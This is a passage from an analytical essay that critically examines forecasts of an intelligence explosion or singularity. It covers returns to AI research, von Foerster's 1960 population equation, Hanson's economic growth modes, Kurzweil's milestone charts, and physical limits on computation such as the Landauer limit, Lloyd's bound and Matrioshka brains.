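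Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and none is entirely below it. The chess estimate gives Felten some support, but Stockfish is a narrow program, and its returns may be weak evidence about AI research in general.

Tadepalli's estimate of *r* depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, a figure pooled from four sources, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, *r*, is 1.07. Three of the four sources measure the cost of training models, but the number of artificial researchers depends on the cost of running them. The one source that measures running costs directly gives a 3.2-fold improvement a year, which would raise *r* to 1.36. Tadepalli considers efficiency growth rates from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, which give values of *r* from about 0.5 to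 2.3. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. Algorithmic efficiency growth was also the input that made Cotra's forecast wrong by decades.

The same paper's second condition is that the share of tasks AI can do must rise fast enough. Otherwise, cheaper artificial researchers do not help for long, because the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and gets returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When the inputs vary at random within their ranges, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence.

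These estimates also leave out factors that could slow the feedback. AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that extra thinking can replace experiments in one version of their model, but not in another where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a few changes that help mainly at larger scale. Gains from such changes might end if the stock of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues add that a training run can take three months or more, however good the software is.

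If *r* is above 1, the acceleration could matter long before the equation reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Davidson and Houlden, who say their exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", expect AI progress over the first year to be more than three times its recent pace and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a new approach to AI.

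Estimates of the exponent therefore now rest partly on measurements, but these do not show whether it is above or below 1. They use only a few years of data, from a period when people did most of the research, and Ho and Whitfill call the available measures of research input and output very imperfect. Better measures would require knowing how AI companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report that breakdown.

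## Forecasts drawn from the record of past growth

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky made an assumption about how research would speed itself up and derived a growth curve from it. Other forecasters started with historical figures. They chose a type of curve, adjusted its constants to minimize the total error against the data, and extended the curve past the last data point.

The type of curve largely decides what kind of answer comes out. An exponential has two constants, a starting level and a growth rate. It gives a finite value for every future year, so it produces a date only if the forecaster adds a threshold, as Bostrom and Moravec did with the brain's computing power. A hyperbola has the form

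N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where *N* is the quantity that grows, *t* is the year, and *K*, *k* and t₀ are constants. As *t* approaches t₀, *N* goes to infinity. The date is one of the constants, so anyone who fits this curve to growing figures will get a date, whether or not the figures contain one. When *k* is 1, the growth rate is 1/(t₀ − t). Growth of 1 per cent a year then puts infinity 100 years away, and growth of 2 per cent puts it 50 years away.

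### The population equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published the most famous of these fits in the journal *Science* in November 1960, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population. Fitted to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, their equation was

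N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent, and the predicted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin measures how widely the data scatter around the curve. It holds only if growth keeps following the curve, which was doubtful.

Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. He searched the middle of the range for a suitable date and found Friday, 13 November 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The date was also his birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

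The equation did well for three decades. *Papers on World Population* (Umpleby) lists the follow-ups "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The growth rate fell below the rate the equation required earlier than that. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts the peak growth rate in the 1960s. By 1995 the equation required growth of 3.1 per cent a year, when the actual rate was about 1.4 per cent, but the population had been so far ahead of the curve that the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s. For the start of 2026 the equation gives 205 billion people. The actual figure is around 8.3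 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

Demographers objected at once. According to Slashdot, one of their points was that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is true but barely weakens the forecast, because the equation's doubling time is about half the time remaining. It doesn't fall to nine months until the middle of 2025, when 120 billion people would already be alive. (The 1960 paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.503. The error doesn't affect the date.) Harold Dorn, a public health expert, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The forecast did prove unreliable, but it took longer than he expected.

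Cohen's own objection is better because it identifies a fault in the model's account of growth, which did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The paper's inference from the model is easier to defend, since it said only what would happen if growth continued as before, and it recommended roughly halving the birth rate. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that such extrapolation is hopeless and that people should act on population growth. MacEachern (2026), who has studied von Foerster's archive, finds the intention harder to pin down in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, because von Foerster always defended the article in print as if it were serious. He once wrote a withering rebuttal to a letter and had to revise it in a hurry when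 the editors told him the letter was a joke.

### What return on investment would growth need?

In his first paper on the subject, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson asked what would have to be true of investments for the economy to grow explosively, rather than fitting a curve to growth. The simplest version of his model has three parts.

1. Investors want a return *r* that makes up for waiting, which he put at 3 per cent a year, and for the growth *g* in consumption per person, since people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save. So r = 3% + g.
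2. Investors receive only a fraction *i* of the total return *A*, because other people benefit too, for example by copying an invention. So r = iA.
3. Total growth is *g* plus population growth *n*, and it equals the total return times the share *s* of capital that goes into making more capital. So g + n = sA.

Combining them, with x = s/i, gives

g = (3% × x − n)/(1 − x)

Growth becomes explosive as *x* approaches 1, provided that *n* stays below 3 per cent. For 1995, Hanson put *g* at 2 per cent and *n* at 1.4 per cent, which makes *r* 5 per cent and *x* 0.68. He guessed that investors get half the benefit, so the total return was 10 per cent. For consumption per person to double every two years, as computing power was doing, *g* would have to be about 35 per cent and the total return would have to be about 75 per cent.

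The worst project that anyone still invests in would have to earn this much. Better projects don't help, because competitors race to start them early and use up the extra profit. A technology that makes one thing very cheap therefore changes little. Hanson argued that even free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it. An advocate of rapid growth would need to show that a technology improves almost every kind of capital at once. Hanson himself offered one candidate, machine intelligence. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Overcoming Bias, his model of an economy with machine intelligence grows by 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3, with output doubling every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

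The 1998 paper also wrongly infers a date from a reasonable model. Hanson calculated *x* for four years and got 13 per cent in 1750, 34 in 1825, 50 in 1905 and 68 in 1995. A straight line through these points reaches 100 per cent around 2150. But the first point rests on data from only two countries, and the model doesn't imply that *x* rises in a straight line. If population growth, *n*, slows to 1 per cent while *g* stays at 2, *x* drops back to 60 per cent.

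The technical appendix also contains two errors. Its formula for *g* gives g + n, or 3.4 per cent for 1995 instead of 2 per cent, and one of its conditions has its inequality sign reversed. Neither error affects the conclusion, and the main text describes the condition correctly.

### A sequence of growth modes

On 5 June 1998 Hanson told the Extropians list that economic history looked like a series of exponential periods, each with much faster growth than the last. The post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), suggested that within about 50 years the economy might begin to double at a rate somewhere between once a month and once every four years. The paper behind it, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), went through several versions. In the May 2000 version, he fitted two models to estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces,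 covering two million years.

The first model adds four exponentials. The second combines three with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a larger *a* makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden.

| Mode | Doubling time in the sum | Doubling time in the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

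Both models fit the estimates closely, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up by the same factor as in an earlier transition. In the blend, farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry 144 times faster than farming. He added a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate". But the sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, gives doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years, an eighty-fold range. The precision comes from the choice of model, and one of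 the three ratios relies on the growth of brains rather than economies.

The timing is even less certain. If a mode ends after the economy has grown by as much as it did in earlier modes, the blend puts the start of the next mode in 1976 or 1996, dates that had already passed. Hanson then tried a different rule, counting only growth during the period when a mode dominates, and got 2067 and 2075. Comparisons with brain growth gave 2072 and 2120. A commenter on Overcoming Bias later complained that "within a century or so" was a weak prediction because most of its readers would be dead before anyone could check it.

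Hanson ran one check himself, which few forecasters of the period did. He refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and asked how much world product would grow by 2000. The sum predicted a factor of 35 and the blend 22, while the actual factor was 37. He still preferred the blend. His published constants imply that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 under the blend, and about 2.4-fold under the sum. It doubled, according to David Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy. So the 6.3-year mode, from which the two-week forecast starts, had not begun on schedule.

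None of this rules out a faster growth mode. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but grants that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern. Hanson also worded his forecast conditionally, and a later version of his abstract, quoted in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, says only that the fit "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. I think the main fault is in the inference, which treats two or three ratios as a sample from a stable distribution.

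### Milestones on a straight line

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used lists of milestones, such as the first mammals, writing and the computer, instead of quantities. He plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line running down towards the present, which he read as evidence that change has accelerated throughout the history of life. To answer the suspicion that he had picked events to fit the line, he combined fifteen lists, most of which other people had compiled for other purposes.

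A list of past events can produce a straight line on logarithmic axes even if change has not accelerated. Suppose its compiler includes three events for every tenfold stretch of the past, so that they fall 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 536, 249 and 115 years. Each gap is 54 per cent of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line whatever the events were. People tend to list the past in this way, including several inventions from the last century but only one new kind of animal from a hundred million years of the distant past. A scholar who compiled a list in the same way in 1500 would have seen change appear to speed up towards 1500.

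Using fifteen lists reduces the effect of any one compiler's quirks, but it doesn't remove their shared tendency to favor recent events, because all fifteen looked back from roughly the same time. The milestones may still reflect some real acceleration, but the chart can't show how much, because nobody has a rule for choosing milestones that doesn't depend on when the chooser lives.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data were among the fifteen lists, objected to Kurzweil's use of them. Modis thought the pace of change follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but later slows. Early data would fit either an exponential or an S-curve, so the line could not support a forecast of continued acceleration. Even if Modis and Kurzweil agreed on the curve, the choice of milestones would still be a problem because it affects the data to which the curve is fitted.

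### How much the ancient figures can support

For most of history, nobody measured population or world product. Hanson took his series from the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated early world product by applying a simple formula to population estimates. Fitting a curve to early output therefore largely repeats the fit to early population. Hanson discarded De Long's oldest entries because they rested on forty-year-old speculation from a single source. His replacements included a population of about ten thousand for two million BC, inferred from genetic evidence. The curve's average error of 1.7 per cent against these estimates shows that the curve is flexible and the estimates are smooth, but not that the estimates are accurate.

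Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the evidence on premodern growth and argued that the early figures are too unreliable to show that growth accelerated continuously. A few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, could have produced much the same record. Forecasters can extrapolate a date for a singularity from a steadily accelerating curve, but not from a series of jumps.

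Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* is the most careful attempt to fit a curve to accelerating economic growth. Its model projects that the economy will reach infinite size this century if past patterns continue. Roodman treated random shocks as part of the growth process. A comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, apparently by Roodman, explains that this is necessary because any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, can fit history if the forecaster adds an error term and leaves it unspecified. The commenter also concedes that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal debate.

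Hyperbolas fitted to past growth give widely different dates for infinity. Hanson's reached it in 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052, give or take ten years, from population, output and financial indices. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust von Foerster's equation, suggests that a date around 2100 also looks reasonable if *k* is 1.17. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record with figures from 10,000 BC to 2023. In that fit, growth was exponential until around 1700 and then became hyperbolic, with an extrapolated infinity in 2030. On that reading, less than three centuries of data support von Foerster's hyperbola, rather than two thousand years. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October 2026 and quoted by Slashdot,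 likewise blamed the failure of von Foerster's forecast on "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

Growth plausibly stopped accelerating because a feedback loop broke. Until then, more people had more ideas, which raised output, and higher output fed more people. According to a report from Open Philanthropy, the loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, and economic growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. If machines could do the work of researchers, higher output could buy more machines, which would restore the loop in much the form that Solomonoff had assumed. But this argument depends on what machines can do and on the returns to research, and population figures from the Roman Empire can't help us estimate either.

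## Physical limits and the claim of million-fold speed

No computer can become infinitely powerful, so if machine improvement ever followed one of the runaway equations, it would eventually have to depart from it. Several of the same writers tried to find that point by calculating how much computing a given amount of energy or matter could do. The two most relevant limits are the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and a bound by Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that relates a computer's speed to the energy it contains.

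### The cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the first limit in 1961. It follows from two laws of thermodynamics: total energy stays constant, and total entropy never falls. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, given what we know about it. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives the limit roughly as follows.

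1. A random bit could be in either of two states. Resetting it to zero leaves only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
3. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of at least kT ln 2.
4. Something has to supply this energy as work.

At room temperature the cost is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second.

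People often quote the formula without its conditions, but cases that don't meet them need other formulas. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that it covers a bit with two equally likely states and a single heat bath, meaning a large body at one temperature that absorbs the heat.

A computer can also avoid most erasures by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer and then running its steps backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank starting state. According to Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, the computer then needs energy only to set up the input, write the output and correct errors. Wolpert doubts that such reversible computing saves any energy, because a machine must wipe everything it stored along the way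 before it can run again. But running the steps backwards is meant to avoid that wiping, so his objection seems to apply only to the inputs, the outputs and the errors.

The Landauer limit therefore applies only to erasing bits. Anyone who uses it to calculate a maximum number of operations assumes that every operation erases a bit.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram could possibly run. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2000 and builds on a theorem that Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had published two years earlier. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. If its average energy is E, counted from the lowest level it can have, this takes a time of at least

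t = πħ/(2E)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A computer can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such moves per second. Dividing the energy among many logic gates does not change the total, because each gate slows down in proportion. For E, Lloyd used all the energy in a kilogram of matter, mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules:

2 × 9.0 × 10^16 ÷ (π × 1.05 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

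The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are extreme. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all of this energy is in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Lloyd assumed that all of it goes into logic, that each bit needs only one particle or other smallest part, and that the builders control the computer's exact state while shielding it from every outside disturbance. A kilogram of matter converted entirely into light in a one-litre box would have a temperature of about 600 million degrees. The computer would also have to work almost entirely reversibly. If every operation erased a bit, it would give off as much power as 4,000 Suns, even at room temperature. Lloyd wrote that engineers might never reach these limits, however ingenious they were.

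Even as a ceiling, the number depends on the further assumption that each operation takes the computer to a distinguishable new state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) cites more than a dozen works, including Lloyd's, that treat the theorem as a speed limit for computing, and shows that the theorem does not set such a limit.

Jordan's counterexample is a theoretical quantum computer with a register that records which step of the program it has reached. In an ordinary machine, such a register holds one definite number. Jordan starts it as a wave spread over as many steps as the program has, and the wave then moves along the sequence. Jordan adds long runs of idle steps before and after the program, so that the wave starts in the first run rather than in the middle of the program. It then crosses the program and ends in the second run, where a measurement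 gives the completed answer. In one worked example, this succeeds at least 88 per cent of the time.

Because the wave is so broad, moving it forward by one step barely changes the state of the whole machine. A program of any length passes through only about three distinguishable states, so the theorem charges for three moves and not for millions. The number of operations per second that each unit of energy supports grows in proportion to the length of the program. (Jordan prints the theorem's minimum time as twice the correct value. Lloyd's own example of a flipping bit would break that version, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

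This does not make computing speed unlimited. With forces of ordinary strength between its parts, Jordan's machine needs less and less energy as programs get longer, but it does not get faster. To make it faster at a fixed energy, the forces would have to grow with the length of the program. Nobody knows whether such a machine could withstand noise. Jordan thinks a speed limit probably returns once we add other physical limits, such as how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel between them.

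A rough version of that limit assumes that each atom stores one bit and that neighbouring atoms are 0.2 nanometres apart. Light takes about 7 × 10^-19 seconds to pass between them. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so it could perform at most about 10^44 operations per second. Lloyd's figure is several million times higher. The lower limit applies only to machines made of ordinary atoms.

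### Computers as large as planets

The Extropians had been discussing enormous computers for years before Lloyd's paper, and called one the size of a planet a Jupiter brain. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, credits the idea to the private Extropians list and "most probably" to a subscriber named Perry Metzger.

*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) gave the subject its fullest treatment. Hanson (1999) announced the paper on 28 December, in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, as a review of the physical limits on density, speed, size, heat and communication. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, recalled in 2022 that he had been "an enthusiastic referee" for the paper.

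One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material, with reversible circuits, molecular memory and a separate radiation shield. The links between processors take up more than 99.9 per cent of its volume, even though only 1 per cent of them are long-range, because the sphere is so large. Doubling a sphere's radius gives it eight times the volume and room for eight times as many processors, but the long links also become twice as long, so the cabling needs sixteen times the space.

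Signal delay is just as restrictive. A later post on Sandberg's blog, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives the average delay between two random points in a sphere of radius R as 36R/(35c), where c is the speed of light. For a sphere as large as Jupiter, this is 0.24 seconds. The post puts delays in the human brain at up to 100 milliseconds and the fastest ordinary firing at about 100 Hz, so a neuron could fire perhaps ten times while a signal crosses the brain. A processor in a Jupiter brain that takes a nanosecond per step would complete 240 million steps before an average message arrived. The machine could do a vast amount of work in parallel, but its parts would have to work almost independently.

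### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, had already called solid planets "an obsolete concept" because of heat. An object the size of Jupiter can't use the full output of a star without melting. If it is solid, most of its energy goes into pumping coolant because, as Bradbury noted, friction losses add up over such distances.

Bradbury proposed surrounding a star with nested shells of orbiting computers, which he named a Matrioshka brain after the Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, each shell further out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, and the outermost radiates into space. Each shell can use the material that works best at its temperature. Bradbury estimated that the shells might use 80 to 90 per cent of the star's energy, compared with about 30 per cent for a single shell. He put their total thinking capacity at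 10^15 to 10^16 times that of the whole human population.

The Landauer limit helps to show what the nesting gains. An ideal shell that absorbs power P at temperature T₁ and radiates it at T₂ can erase at most

P(1/T₂ − 1/T₁)/(k ln 2)

bits per second. In a sum over all the shells the temperatures in between cancel, which leaves only the star's surface temperature and that of the outermost shell. The nest can therefore erase no more bits than a single perfect shell as cold as its outer layer. Its advantage is practical, because no known material works well over the whole range.

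A colder outer shell can erase more bits, but it has to be much larger. To radiate the Sun's output at 300 kelvin (near room temperature), a shell needs a radius 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and light crosses it in half an hour. A shell at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits per second, but its radius would be 100 times as large and light would take two days to cross it. The best design therefore depends on whether a problem needs many operations or quick communication, as Bradbury pointed out.

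Readers of the Extropians list debated the design in December 1999. *Reversible computing & MBrains* (Bradbury 1999) answers an objection from Wei Dai, a cryptographer, who thought the shells inefficient because every computer would be "polluting everyone else with waste heat". Dai proposed instead that a cold central sphere compute reversibly and send its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilisation, or to black holes, to be erased.

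Bradbury replied that in his design heat travels only outwards, so the shells would not heat one another in the way Dai feared. He had not thought of using black holes and found the idea very interesting, but he doubted that anyone could cool a single large sphere. Drexler had calculated that computers made of molecular rods, running at a billion steps per second, would give off 10^12 watts per cubic metre, more than any coolant could remove. Bradbury added that even in a cube one centimetre across, Drexler's coolant has to move at close to the speed of sound. His reply does not quite answer Dai's proposal, because Drexler's figure is for a machine that gives off its heat where it computes, and Dai wanted to move the erasures, and so most of the heat, elsewhere.

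In the same message Bradbury withdrew a statement from earlier that morning, which had credited two other physicists instead of Landauer with the finding that erasing bits takes energy. He had also told a reader that his paper on the design was "more a collection of notes", and the draft carried a warning that nobody had reviewed it. At least one of Bradbury's calculations was off by a factor of a billion.

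### A warp bubble as a way around the limits

A large enough computer faces another limit, because matter packed too densely collapses into a black hole. In June 1999 Yudkowsky read a news article about a paper by the physicist Chris Van Den Broeck, who had described a bubble of warped space that is microscopic from the outside but 200 metres wide inside. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *TECH*, "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains". He imagined folding many Jupiter brains into such pockets, joining them into a larger brain, and perhaps folding that one up too. He argued that because human intelligence kept raising the apparent limits of physics, a greater intelligence would never reach a ceiling, and he doubted that there was one.

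Hanson answered about ten hours later. He had read the physics paper itself the day before and made three points about it. First, Van Den Broeck had modelled the pocket as completely empty. Second, the bubble needed a few grams of negative mass (a hypothetical kind of matter), so the calculation would probably break down if the bubble held more than a few grams of ordinary matter, and anything heavier might collapse into a black hole. Jupiter is about thirty orders of magnitude heavier than a few grams. Third, the surface was so small that very little information could pass through it.

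Hanson gave the surface area as 2,000 Planck lengths, but the Planck length is a unit of length, so he presumably meant the width. (It is about 10^-35 metres, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to fail.) The slip doesn't affect his point. Physicists think a surface can enclose at most about 10^69 bits per square metre, so a sphere 2,000 Planck lengths wide would hold at most a few million bits, less than a megabyte. It is uncertain whether this limit applies to warped pockets.

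Yudkowsky wrongly inferred that a planet's worth of computers could fit inside a space from a result that was only about the shape of that space when empty. His broader argument, that people have often been wrong about where the limits are, has some force. Jordan's paper later showed this for a bound that physicists had used for years. But the argument can't be used to predict which other limits will turn out to be wrong.

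### Does computing get cheaper in a colder universe?

Eighteen years later the Landauer limit led Sandberg himself into a more serious mistake. He and two colleagues were trying to explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. Their answer was that the aliens might be waiting. Erasing a bit costs kT ln 2, and the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, now about 3 kelvin, is falling as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that it will approach a final value of 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy should then pay for more erasures by a factor of

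3 ÷ (2.7 × 10^-30) ≈ 10^30

Even reversible computers have to erase some bits to correct errors, and erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore gather its resources early and wait until space was colder to use them. This strategy is called aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The division is correct, and the idea was popular. Hanson counted at least fifteen news articles about it in his blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*. One reader looked at the physics and judged it correct "as far as I can tell" in a forum post that shared the paper's title, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*.

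Sandberg and his colleagues chose the wrong T because they assumed that the heat from erasures has to go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that it can go anywhere that can still absorb entropy, and that the universe is full of such places. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one produces work that can be used to erase bits, and the entropy from the bits goes into the cold body. This can continue until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The total number of bits erased is at most the difference between the final and initial entropy of the two bodies, divided by k ln 2. This limit does not depend on the temperature of outer space, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

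This is one of the conditions that Wolpert listed, since Landauer's formula in its simple form assumes a single heat bath. The arithmetic and the inputs were fine, but the model was wrong because it treated the background radiation as the only place to put entropy.

The 2019 comment also works out when patience would pay. Suppose a civilisation has brought everything it owns to one temperature, T_R, so that its only remaining source of work is the difference between that and the colder background at T. The number of bits it can erase is then proportional to

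T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

This comes to 6.7 if the background is ten times colder than the reserves, and to 94, or fourteen times as much, if it is a hundred times colder. A civilisation that used each small temperature drop as it came would get almost nothing from the later cooling. Waiting does help at that stage, but the civilisation would first have to control and use up all the matter within its reach. Until then it could trap some of the background radiation in insulated boxes, run engines between its warmer reserves and the boxes, and put the entropy from its erasures into the trapped radiation. The falling temperature is therefore a reason to take over more of the universe sooner, which is nearly the opposite of the original advice.

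Bennett, who had worked on the physics of computing since the years after Landauer's paper, was probably one of the people best qualified to check this argument. Before publishing, the three critics summarised the argument, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair. The correction came 21 months after the paper it corrected.

### A millisecond against a nanosecond

These ceilings lie so far above present machines that they don't say much about the first AI to match a person. For that, the more influential number was a ratio of speeds. It goes back at least to June 1989, when Merkle posted his article on the brain to sci.nanotech. The article gives the brain 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, and then looks ahead to a desktop computer, built by mature nanotechnology, that performs 10^25 gate operations per second. With the right software, Merkle wrote, it would have abilities "equivalent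 to a billion to a trillion human beings". The division behind this is

10^25 ÷ 10^16 = 10^9 and 10^25 ÷ 10^13 = 10^12

The two sides use different units. A gate operation combines one or two bits, while a synapse operation changes a neuron's voltage by a graded amount, which an ordinary chip needs many gates to imitate. Even one floating-point operation takes, very roughly, a few thousand gate operations. If we accept Carlsmith's 10^15 floating-point operations per second for a brain, the brain needs a few times 10^18 gate operations per second, and Merkle's desktop matches a few million people. That is hundreds of times below the bottom of his range.

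The machine would also have to be reversible. If each gate operation erased a bit at room temperature, it would use at least 29 kilowatts, which is about as much as fifteen electric heaters and a lot for a desktop machine.

Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician active in cryonics, replied to the article on a cryonics mailing list, and Hall copied the exchange to the newsgroup. Donaldson wrote that he might find reasons to doubt the figure by a factor of ten, but that this was "trivia" and the real issue was what such an estimate signifies. As Merkle restated his objections, Donaldson argued that hardware is no use without software, and that someone also has to know how to connect the gates so that they do what a brain does. He also argued that a single number for computing power has little meaning, because a computer designed for one problem will beat a similar computer designed for another.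 Finally, he said that much of what we know about computers that take one step at a time may not apply to computers that take many steps at once.

Merkle granted most of this, but did not think it changed the outcome. He argued that people would solve the software problem, if necessary by imaging a brain in molecular detail, copying the function of each small part and connecting the copies in the same pattern, without understanding the whole. He also answered the point about specialised machines well, noting that the brain already performs these tasks and so sets a minimum for what a machine designed for them could do with the same resources.

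He then argued that future computers would solve the problems that people solve "over one million times faster", because their basic delay would be less than one nanosecond, compared with about one millisecond in the brain. These computers could also work on a million or more problems in parallel.

The ratio compares one synapse with one gate, and one gate does much less. If imitating a synapse takes 30 gates in a row, a nanosecond per gate becomes 30 nanoseconds per synapse, and the advantage drops to about 33,000. Merkle had said that future gates would be quite a bit faster than a nanosecond, which could make up the difference. He also wrote that a device with a million times the brain's capacity would solve a problem a million times more quickly. That holds only if the extra capacity comes from faster parts, because a million machines can solve a million problems in the time of one without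 necessarily solving any single problem a million times sooner.

The speed of light, at least, does not rule out a million-fold speedup. In Merkle's example, recognising an image takes 100 milliseconds, during which a signal travels about 10 centimetres. A million times faster, the task would take 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, far enough to cross a machine the size of a large room.

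Power is more of a problem. A brain uses 20 watts. A copy that ran a million times as fast and used the same energy per operation would need 20 megawatts, about as much as a small town. The power needed for million-fold speed therefore depends on how much less energy per operation a machine can use than the brain does.

### How close is the brain to the limit?

The Landauer limit suggests that there is a lot of room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency. By Karlheinz Meier's estimate, passing one signal across a synapse takes about 10^-14 joules. That is more than three million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at body temperature. If a machine needed only one such erasure per signal, it could use about 3 watts to run 10^15 synapses a million times faster than a brain does.

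One erasure is surely too few, but physicists have other reasons to think that the brain is far from the limit. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, so he expected it to be very far from the theoretical best. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within a factor of about a hundred of Landauer's bound. He estimated that silicon computers are seven or eight orders of magnitude above it. He also thought evolution had probably pushed the brain hard towards efficiency because the brain uses so much of the body's energy. The brain could still be far from the limit, since evolution could only work with cells.

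In January 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, argued that the brain is near the practical limit of energy efficiency. He said the energy needed to erase a bit is the wrong comparison, because a reliable computer needs much more energy per bit and spends most of it moving information. The brain stores each memory at the synapse that uses it, so it only moves the outputs of neurons. A conventional chip must fetch every stored number from memory, which he estimated is about 10,000 times less efficient.

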